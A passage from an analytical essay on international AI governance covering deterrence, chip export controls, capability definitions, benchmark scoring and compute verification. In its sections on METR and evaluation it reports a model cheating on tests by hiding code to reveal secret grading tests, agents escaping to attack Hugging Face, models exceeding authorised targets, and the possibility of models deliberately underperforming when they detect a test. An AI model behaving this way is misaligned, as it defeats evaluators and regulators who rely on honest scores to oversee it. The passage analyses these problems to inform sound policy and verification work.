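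Intelsat's partners also had more bargaining power than partners in an AI institution would, since the United States can train a model alone. It needed other countries to build Intelsat's global network because an international telephone call requires a ground station at each end.

Countries would also argue over how to share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that copying a scientific discovery costs almost nothing, so a new drug design is easy to share. Profits from automating office work are harder to share, because a dollar paid to Brazil cannot also go to Japan. Their proposal would let many countries join the ban but admit only carefully selected people to the most sensitive research. Countries with no one in that group would have to trust its members.

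### A single target for thieves

A laboratory with the world's only advanced AI would be a target for every capable intelligence service. Hausenloy and colleagues would cut it off from the internet, divide researchers into separate groups, monitor their private lives and threaten leakers with prison. They cite the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, as evidence that 130,000 people can keep a secret. The example is a poor one, because Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb was close to a copy.

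The risk of theft from a joint laboratory should be compared with the risk from several companies that each guard their own models. If five companies each had an independent 5% chance of losing a model in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 23%. One well-guarded laboratory might have a lower risk, though a theft from it could be worse, since nobody else would have a comparable model.

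A forum discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests splitting a model's parameters into encrypted pieces and giving them to different founding members, which would make a stored model harder to steal. Running the model would still require combining the pieces, so the computers that do this would need heavy protection.

### Slow decisions

The IAEA took decades to acquire its present powers. Maas and Villalobos trace its development from its founding in 1957, through its first safeguards document in 1961 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, to much stronger inspections in 1997. ITER, a fusion reactor that 35 countries are building in France, has also been discouragingly slow. Its members signed the agreement in 2006 and hoped to switch the reactor on in 2016, but now expect to start research in 2034.

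Governments set up Intelsat quickly, under interim agreements in 1964, and it launched its first satellite the following year. They did not start negotiating permanent terms until 1969, and those took effect in 1973, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. An AI body could also start with temporary rules. Forethought also proposes giving other countries a say in only a few decisions and letting the United States run the project from day to day. This would make the project faster, but it would return to the United States some of the power that the project was meant to spread.

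Slow decisions do the most harm in a body that sets standards while companies keep developing AI. They matter less in a laboratory with a monopoly, because if nobody else is allowed to build advanced AI, a committee that takes an extra year delays the benefits but doesn't let a rival take the lead. The laboratory would still need someone with the authority to shut down a dangerous model without waiting for a vote.

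Ho and colleagues suggest that a smaller group of leading or like-minded countries could deal with urgent risks first. They warn that this may make it harder to bring other countries in later.

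## The case for deterrence and export controls in place of a treaty

A ban or a joint laboratory would need the consent of the United States, whose government rejects any global control of AI. Some strategists think rivals can limit each other's AI development without an agreement. A country can threaten to attack an AI project it fears, or refuse to sell its rivals the chips they need.

### Why a country would fear a rival's lead

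*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known deterrence plan, called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Under this plan, if a country makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. Since every country expects this response, none should make the bid.

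If an American project were close to superintelligence, China's leaders would have a reason to stop it early. If the Americans lost control of it, China would be in danger along with everyone else. If they kept control, they might soon design weapons that China could not defend against, and perhaps a way to neutralise its nuclear forces. An American promise of peaceful use wouldn't help much, because nobody could enforce it afterwards. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the argument, describes a hypothetical in which Beijing is in the lead instead.

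This fear depends on the size of the lead. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China is only about six months behind and doubt that a sudden jump will widen the gap. They also think China could probably steal an American model, and that nuclear forces might survive whatever a superintelligence devised. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that automated AI research could turn a short lead into a decisive one. If AI took over research and made it ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of work at the rival's slower pace.

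### From spying to open attack

The plan sets out a series of escalating responses, each serving as a warning that the next will be worse. A worried country starts by spying on the rival's project, which intelligence agencies presumably do already. It can then interfere covertly to slow the work, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally attack the data centres physically, backed by the threat of a wider war.

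Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain to each other in advance how they would escalate a conflict, and to separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also suggest building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

They compare the result to mutual assured destruction, in which no nuclear power attacks another because the victim would strike back. The two kinds of deterrence work quite differently:

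| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What it deters | A nuclear attack | A bid to build superintelligence first |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What makes the threat credible | Weapons that survive a first strike | Data centres that a rival can find and damage |
| What would undermine it | A reliable defence against missiles | Hidden, scattered or well-protected data centres |

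In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and say their idea is closer to American efforts to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. That comparison isn't very reassuring, because China, unlike Iran, has hundreds of nuclear missiles with which to answer an attack.

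### Would anyone see a bid in time?

AI improves in small steps, none of which is as unmistakable as a missile launch or looks serious enough to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem". MIRI's *Refining MAIM* similarly criticizes red lines that nobody can monitor.

Hendrycks and Khoja do name a trigger, a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation with no human involvement. They also think a vague threat can work. For example, American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without specifying the threshold, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

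But the trigger may be hard to recognise. Amodei already says that AI is speeding up AI research, and there may be no single day on which it goes from helping the researchers to replacing them. David Abecassis of MIRI has argued that the last stage could take days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under most projections it would take months to years. They may be right, but a government relying on deterrence would be taking the risk that they are wrong.

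Deterrence also requires rivals to see what is happening inside the laboratory. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this is harder than the plan assumes, and Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists this difficulty among the main limits of the nuclear comparison. Satellites can find a giant data centre, but their images don't show whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to design a new model. Hendrycks and Khoja think spies inside the company could find out, because security at most laboratories is lax.

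OpenAI took days to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, which suggests another way deterrence could go wrong. If escaped American agents damaged a Chinese data centre, Chinese officials might reasonably take it for deliberate sabotage and escalate. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack, but a country wrongly blamed for one could still face retaliation.

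### Would sabotage work, and could it start a war?

Mazarr says neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a company can rebuild a data centre or move its training run elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the hardware costs billions of dollars, gives off too much heat to hide easily underground, and comes from supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years.

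A hypothetical example shows why a country considering sabotage needs accurate intelligence about its rival's project. The country rates domination by the rival and a major war as losses of 100 points each. Sabotage has a 60% chance of stopping the project and a 20% chance of starting a war. If the country is certain that the rival is about to succeed, an attack prevents an average loss of 60 points and adds an average loss of 20 from the risk of war. If it is unsure, an attack is still worthwhile as long as the chance that the danger is real is above one in three. A country that attacks when the chance is just above one in three will hit a harmless project almost two times out of three.

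Now suppose the rival protects its data centres so well that only missiles could damage them, with a 30% chance of success and a 40% chance of war. Attacking then loses points even when the danger is certain, so the threat becomes a bluff unless the attacker fears domination more than war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of military force remains, and the standoff becomes very unstable.

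Good security is therefore a problem for the plan. As *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains, laboratories would need to be secure enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing a model, but open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work. The range of security that meets both conditions may be narrow, and the companies are trying to exceed it. Anthropic delayed its next model in November partly to protect the model's parameters from theft. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting projects so heavily that a rival sees the protection as an escalation, but a company can't easily defend itself against thieves while staying open to foreign intelligence services.

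Mazarr and his RAND colleagues had also objected that a country loses its AI project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it, so it might as well keep going and hope to finish first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals would aim their threats at the riskiest methods, so a country could keep a safer project, and that defending against sabotage would use up money and time. This reply works for a government that wants good AI, but less well for one that thinks finishing second means defeat.

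The last objection is that the threat could itself cause a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack, so even sabotage without missiles could be extremely dangerous. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studies the other with growing paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the race itself creates this danger, and that states would consider sabotage even if nobody had ever written about MAIM. They have a point, but announcing the threat as policy would also make it harder for a leader to back down after a false alarm.

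The US and Chinese governments don't seem to be following the theory so far. Trump's slogan about winning comes close to announcing a bid for dominance, and China has responded mainly with diplomacy. Mazarr thinks Chinese experts see AI competition as a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

He would have both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each spreads out and protects its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience, and would neither try to win the race nor slow it. These plans carry less risk of war than MAIM if AI advances gradually, but they do little to stop a developer from building an AI it can't control.

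### From deterrence to an agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja don't think threats should last forever. In their view, the simplest form of MAIM needs no treaty, but more stable forms include inspections and enforcement. A country is unlikely to accept a halt unless it can detect and stop cheating, and the threat of sabotage provides a way to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* also leaves room for countries to develop more powerful AI later, slowly and under close supervision.

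Deterrence is therefore closer to a treaty than it first looks, because the MIRI draft treaty also relies on force as a last resort. The main difference is that the treaty's members would agree beforehand on what is forbidden and allow inspections, which would make a mistaken attack less likely.

### Chip controls in late 2026

Export controls restrain a rival by denying it an input. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Sellers need a Commerce Department licence for chips above certain performance levels, including those made with American technology in factories abroad, mainly in Taiwan. The controls don't require China's agreement, but they also don't bind American laboratories, so they can slow the country in second place without limiting the leader.

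The US has loosened its export controls at times as well as tightened them. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The Commerce Department began considering licences case by case in January 2026. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory, and Nvidia had already released a faster generation of chips.

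On 16 November 2026, as Trump set off for his meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, the department tightened the rules again. Chinese companies had been training models on chips in other countries' data centres, so the new rule restricts exports to those centres. Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need American licences for the most advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips*. The department was also under pressure over reports that it had ignored smuggling.

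A supplier can cut off access to finished models as well as chips. In June 2026, foreign users briefly lost access to two Anthropic models. A cutoff works at once because customers who use a model over the internet have no copy of it. It has no effect on open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and it gives every foreign customer, including friendly ones, a reason to look for a supplier that can't cut off their access.

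China can also withhold exports from the United States. Under an informal truce, China kept exporting critical minerals while Washington held off on new technology restrictions. Beijing said the November rule broke the two sides' consensus and promised "necessary measures", according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

### Pax Silica

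No single country controls the whole supply of chips. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* notes that the chain includes the Dutch machine maker and two Japanese firms that produce about half of the world's silicon wafers for advanced electronics. In December 2025 the United States therefore started Pax Silica, a group of partner countries that cooperate on chips, minerals, energy and data centres. The other original signatories were Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

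The group's stated aim is to reduce dependence on China (Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026)). Closer cooperation among these suppliers also gives Washington more influence over what China can buy. The group has no rule on how capable AI may be. Thirty-five countries have signed a separate statement committing them to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

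Many countries don't want to choose a side. According to Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica*, Singapore and the Philippines are the only members from Southeast Asia, because their neighbours see joining as publicly committing to Washington. Joining also gives members little protection. Singapore was one of the seven founders, but less than a year later it was on the list of countries whose companies need licences.

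### Does denial work?

Smugglers evade the export controls. The Financial Times reported that they sold at least $1 billion of Nvidia's best chips in China in three months of 2025, though Reuters could not confirm it (Asia Financial's *China Steps up Checks on Nvidia AI Chips at Major Ports*). At the H100's price of about $31,000, $1 billion would buy about 32,000 chips. A single cluster of that size, with each chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, could reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three months. Smuggled chips probably cost more and go to many buyers, so any one buyer would have less computing power than this.

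The controls seem to limit supply despite the leaks, since companies wouldn't pay smugglers if they could buy enough chips legally. The Business Times reported an Institute for Progress forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from renting abroad and another 7% from smuggling. If the new rule stopped both, China would have about 60% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. But if the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, as an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues suggests, better methods would make up the difference in under six months. This figure is rough, because it ignores the chips that researchers need to discover those methods and assumes perfect enforcement, which won't happen.

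Denying China chips also encourages it to make its own. The day after the announcement, shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6%, while those of China's largest contract chip maker rose by as much as 9%. Beijing had already told large technology firms in 2025 to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips and sent customs officers to check for them at ports, although engineers at Chinese companies said Nvidia's chips were still better.

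People often judge the controls by how far Chinese models trail American ones. In a comparison published in January 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that Chinese models had trailed by about seven months on average since 2023. Epoch had also estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, were about three months behind the best models overall. That estimate is a less direct measure of China's lag because it includes open-weight models from American and European companies and leaves out Chinese models whose developers keep the parameters private.

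Even a seven-month gap between American and Chinese models doesn't show what the controls achieved, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. Chinese developers can also learn from published methods and from the answers of American models, neither of which chip controls restrict. Test scores don't measure how many copies of a model its owner can run, and a shortage of chips might reduce that number more than it lowers the scores.

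Successful chip controls would create a problem for anyone who also favours deterrence, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do. The further China falls behind, the more it has to fear from an American breakthrough and the stronger its reason to sabotage one. The November rule may also make China's AI work harder to monitor, since companies that can no longer rent chips in Malaysia will try to run more of that work at home.

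## Can a capability limit be defined and measured?

A limit on AI must let developers know before they exceed it. Drafters can describe the forbidden machine in words, set a maximum score on a test, or cap the computation used in training. None of these measures capability very well, for different reasons.

### "Match or exceed" and the systems of 2026

On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Casar published their first definition of superintelligence, AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra the same day, so the definition can be tried on a real product.

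The ban could reasonably be read as covering Astra. OpenAI claims leading results for it in programming, cybersecurity, science, professional work and the use of ordinary computer programs. It also reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The definition requires a broad range of fields, not all of them, and few people could match Astra in even two of these.

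Another reasonable reader would say Astra falls short, because a high score on problems with known answers is weak evidence that a model could do a year of good work in a job where nobody has written the problems down. ARC Prize, the foundation behind one of Astra's best results, takes a similar view. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it declines to call the model AGI and points out that the benchmark's puzzles, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and a narrow scope.

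The two readers could disagree about which humans the definition means. ARC Prize compares Astra with ordinary people, while a law firm would compare it with a lawyer. Astra might match ordinary people at nearly everything they do on a screen and still be worse than good professionals in many fields.

The definition also covered AI that someone could "easily" modify to reach the human level. An engineer can connect a model to a search engine, a notebook and a few programs in an afternoon. If that counts as an easy modification, a regulator has to judge each model by the most capable system anyone could build around it, and nobody knows in advance what that system would be.

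The revised definition, which Common Dreams quotes, covers only AI that exceeds people "across most domains". OpenAI's lawyers would find this easier to accept, but somebody has to list the domains to apply it. Suppose a regulator lists nine. A model that beats people in four of them, including mathematics and programming, is legal. If the regulator then splits mathematics and programming into three fields each, the list has thirteen domains and the model is ahead in eight. Its developer now faces dissolution even though the model hasn't changed.

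TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi* reports that ControlAI praised the bill's other test, whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity, because it targets the danger itself without specifying how such a machine would work. This is probably the better half of the definition. But two experts could study the same model and disagree about whether it meets the test, and they could not safely run the experiment that would settle the question.

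Caleb Max, who heads a trade group that favours business-friendly AI laws, warned that some executives could say they had already crossed the bill's threshold, which would make the bill a ban on AI in practice. He may be exaggerating, but the bill partly supports his concern. TRT Haber reports that the bill's warning signs of superintelligence include the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up, and Amodei says AI has begun to speed up that research.

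Courts often give vague words a meaning by deciding cases. Nobody can define "reasonable care" exactly, but judges have clarified it over thousands of cases. That method requires many ordinary cases in which a mistake is tolerable, and the first case about superintelligence might come too late. Vague words are also a poor basis for prison sentences, because American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

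For the temporary pause, the sponsors chose a numerical threshold instead. The House version generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Counting integer operations closes a small loophole, since a developer who trained a model with integer arithmetic could otherwise claim to have used no floating-point operations.

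### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A test score looks more objective than a verbal definition. ARC-AGI-3 is a useful example because ARC Prize designed it to measure how far AI still is from AGI. The player gets a series of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, and must explore each one, work out its rules and goal, and plan how to reach the goal. People can solve all of the games. The score compares the player's number of moves with a human baseline, so wasted moves lose points. To set the baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who finished each level.

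A model can't play without a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of the earlier play it can access. ARC Prize published results for Astra with two harnesses on the same day. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense the record when it gets long.

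Users can also set how much the model reasons before each move. Some of the results were:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores were therefore 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other. A treaty that banned any model scoring above 90% would ban Astra only with the second harness. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

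Neither harness is wrong. ARC Prize wants the same plain conditions for every company's model so that it can compare them, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games without special help. OpenAI thinks tests should use the settings that its customers use. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, describes how the official harness of the time handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move and, once the record passed 175,000 characters, dropped the oldest moves as well. With both problems fixed, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

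OpenAI's approach is better for a safety limit, because a dangerous model can do damage with whatever help its owner gives it. But a company that wanted to stay below a legal maximum would have a strong incentive to use the plain harness.

OpenAI also estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. People can finish every game, but they lose points for detours. A law that banned machines for matching people on this narrow test would still have to choose between 48% and 100% as the human level.

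Such figures are easy to mix up. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The two scores came from different harnesses, so part of the apparent leap was due to a change in the test.

### Eleven hours, or more than 270

METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its test has more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Models usually do well on short tasks and badly on long ones, so METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that this length is the time a person would need, not how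 long the model runs.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. In one case, the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the secret tests its work would have to pass. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

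The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

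Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer who wants to know whether the model can do the job as asked. It makes less sense for a limit meant to prevent loss of control, because a regulator should worry about a model that can break into the grading system. Counting cheating as success would also be wrong, since finding a hole in a test is poor evidence that the model could have written the software.

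METR dealt with this by turning to the long-term trend and benchmark results from OpenAI, which led it to believe that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals at software and research tasks. That conclusion seems sensible, but it relies on expert judgement. A law that banned any model with a horizon above 40 hours would not allow for such judgement, and whether GPT-5.6 Sol was legal would depend on a scoring rule.

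### When the model notices the test

A test also measures a model's full capability only if the model performs as well as it can. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and a model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform. Developers usually want high scores, but they would want low ones under a legal maximum and might even train their models to underperform. Volkswagen faced a similar incentive under emissions limits. In 2015 it admitted that software in its diesel cars had detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them.

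This makes a good result hard to interpret. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra may behave better, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR had written in June that it could become more worried if later models showed much less bad behaviour, because of that second possibility. Capability tests have the same problem, since a low score can't prove that a model is unable to do something, even though a high score can show that it is able to.

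### The arithmetic of a compute threshold

A developer can calculate training computation before the run starts, and a model can't lower the figure by playing dumb. Take the invented model with 100 billion parameters from the start, and give it 15 trillion tokens of training data. The rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives:

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is just under 10²⁵, the threshold for both the European presumption of systemic risk and the American bill's pause. The developer could use up to about 16.7 trillion tokens before crossing it. The model's abilities just above the threshold would be almost the same as just below it.

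A treaty would also need to specify which parameters the formula counts, because many models use only some of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the active parameters and about 6 × 10²⁵ with all of them. The smaller figure is correct, since unused parameters do no arithmetic, but the larger one would put the model well above the European threshold.

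Drafters disagree on where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, only four of which give a number. The lowest ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP, in the MIRI draft. The highest, in Aguirre's proposal and at least one other, is 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times greater.

### How better methods loosen a fixed cap

Scher and colleagues cite an efficiency gain of about threefold each year. At that rate, after three years a fixed cap would allow a model that once needed 3³ = 27 times the capped amount of computation. At sixfold a year, the factor is 6³ = 216, so a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow a model that once needed 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is above even Aguirre's ceiling.

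Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation language models needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over three years, halving every eight months would reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 23, but the plausible range runs from 6 to nearly 150.

Epoch measured performance by how well a model predicts text, and progress in hacking or biology may be faster or slower. Some improvements may also bring their full benefit only in very large training runs, so a small developer working below a cap would gain less from them. Threefold is a reasonable central guess. Sixfold is above Epoch's range, though it could become realistic if AI takes over much of the research.

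*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier systems doubles about every six months, or quadruples each year. A fixed threshold therefore catches more models over time, while the models just below it become more capable. A legislature would have to keep raising the threshold to regulate only the largest few developers, but keep lowering it to maintain the same limit on ability.

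### Computation after training

The formula covers only the main training run. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that a growing share of a system's ability now comes from later stages. Developers can let a model reason for longer, have it try a problem many times, or give it software that supplies tools and memory. They can also transfer a large model's abilities to one small enough to run on a home computer. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ if the model uses more computation while it runs.

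The extra computation can be small. The invented model performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token. If it makes 1,000 attempts at a hard problem, each with 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about two millionths of what its training took. Repeated attempts help most when somebody can tell which one succeeded, as with a mathematical proof or a break-in. Doing this for a million problems would take more computation than training the model did, so a company might not offer it to every customer, but an attacker may need to solve only a few.

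*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes a disagreement over whether a threshold should include computation from these later stages. Counting further training is fairly simple, and California's law already does so. Counting everyday use would work badly because the total would never stop growing, so a weak but popular chatbot would eventually pass any threshold.

Aguirre would instead limit how fast a system runs. *How to Catch a GPU* lists his ceiling as 10²⁰ operations per second, which would let the hypothetical model produce 500 million tokens per second, enough for ten million copies writing 50 tokens per second each. This limit might stop a gigantic swarm of copies, but it wouldn't restrict a single very capable one.

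### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept many of these criticisms. They mostly want to use the thresholds to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* calls them an "initial filter". According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), lawmakers use training computation mainly because it is an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems early.

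Belfield adds that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so everyone below the threshold avoids the burden. Officials can also demand an audit before a training run starts, when there is no model yet to test.

Ansari cites a harsher critic, the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls the thresholds shortsighted. She argues that the relationship between training computation and risk is unstable, and that more computation doesn't always mean more risk. This is a serious problem for a ban but a tolerable one for a filter, because a filter that catches a harmless model only delays the developer for testing, while a ban prevents anyone from using the model.

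A filter also makes it easier to deal with dangerous models that fall below the computation threshold. The European Commission can designate a smaller model if it learns that the model is unusually capable, whereas a ban based on computation alone would leave that model legal. The MIRI draft reduces this risk with a very low ceiling and supervision well below it, but it also prohibits many models that are probably harmless.

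### Revising the number, or adding to it

The simplest fix is to let someone change the threshold. The Standard reports that under the House bill, the secretary of the new AI department would adjust it every year. Congress wouldn't have to vote on each change, but one official could then move a company in or out of the pause, and companies would lobby hard over every revision.

Other proposals would measure more than computation. Ansari describes Watson's plan for a weighted framework that would include other sources of ability. It might track capability better than computation alone, but experts would argue over each weight, and a developer might work out which changes to its system raised the total least. Ansari also cites Pistillo and colleagues, who would keep the computation thresholds but add capability tests and monitoring after release.

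Combining a compute threshold, testing and a verbal definition seems the most workable approach. A regulator would use the compute threshold to identify in advance which training runs to examine. Examiners would then test the model with the strongest harness they could build, and use the verbal definition to decide which abilities matter. They would still have to explain how they weighed conflicting results, much as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

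Ansari proposes adding controls on models while they run, and found that fifteen of the twenty possible controls rely on technology already in commercial use. None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

A company that disagreed with its national regulator could usually appeal to a court, but governments in a treaty would have to settle such disputes among themselves while the methods kept improving. If they took two years to agree on a lower compute cap, the old cap would by then allow models that had once needed nine times as much computation, if efficiency improved threefold a year, or 36 times as much if it improved sixfold.

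## Can compliance be verified?

Even a well-chosen limit does little good if governments can't tell whether their rivals are keeping to it. For AI, verification mostly means keeping track of chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into four questions:

1. Did the operator really do the work it declared?
2. Does that work comply with the rules?
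3. Are the declared data centres also doing something else?
4. Does the operator have chips that it hasn't declared?

A cheat has to evade only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If inspectors catch 95% of violations at known sites but only 20% at hidden ones, a careful cheat will build a hidden site, and the whole system will catch it only about 20% of the time.

Chips are much easier to track than software. At one byte per parameter, the DeepSeek-V3 model takes up about 671 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Ten thousand H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts and need a large cooling plant. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register each new chip before it ships.

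Once chips are registered, inspectors wouldn't have to visit every one. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and has secretly moved 10,000 of them. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Sampling works only for chips on the register.

### Finding hidden sites

Chips sold before an agreement are harder to trace. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch searched only for large sites, using permits, company documents and satellite images, and the sites it found housed 15% of the total.

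The table shows how the signs of a hidden site weaken as the site gets smaller. It also shows how long the site would take to reach two of the proposed or existing thresholds if each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

| Hidden H100s | What an outsider might notice | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 79 years |
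| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's | 1 month | 8 years |
| 10,000 | A large cooling plant on a fairly small building | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | A giant site that is difficult to disguise | 7 hours | 1 month |

In one test, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. Satellites would therefore be fairly useful for enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but much less useful for enforcing the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that the search for hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as the limit falls. If the owner is actively hiding a site, the search cannot rule out even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

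Intelligence agencies can probably do better than researchers using public data. If tracking new chips worked, the owner of a secret site would also struggle to replace old ones, although better training methods would let the old chips do more.

### Shavit's scheme for checking a training run

Inspectors still have to find out what the known chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) worked out a scheme that many later proposals build on. (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.) A chip's firmware, its basic control software, would occasionally save a copy of the model parameters held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep records of every training run, and an inspector could later retrieve a saved copy and ask the developer which run produced it.

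If the developer's records give the parameters at steps 40,000 and 41,000 of a run and the data used between them, the inspector can repeat those thousand steps on separate chips and check whether the parameters come out nearly the same. A saved copy of parameters that matches no declared run would suggest a secret run. Shavit would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock, but would exempt consumer devices.

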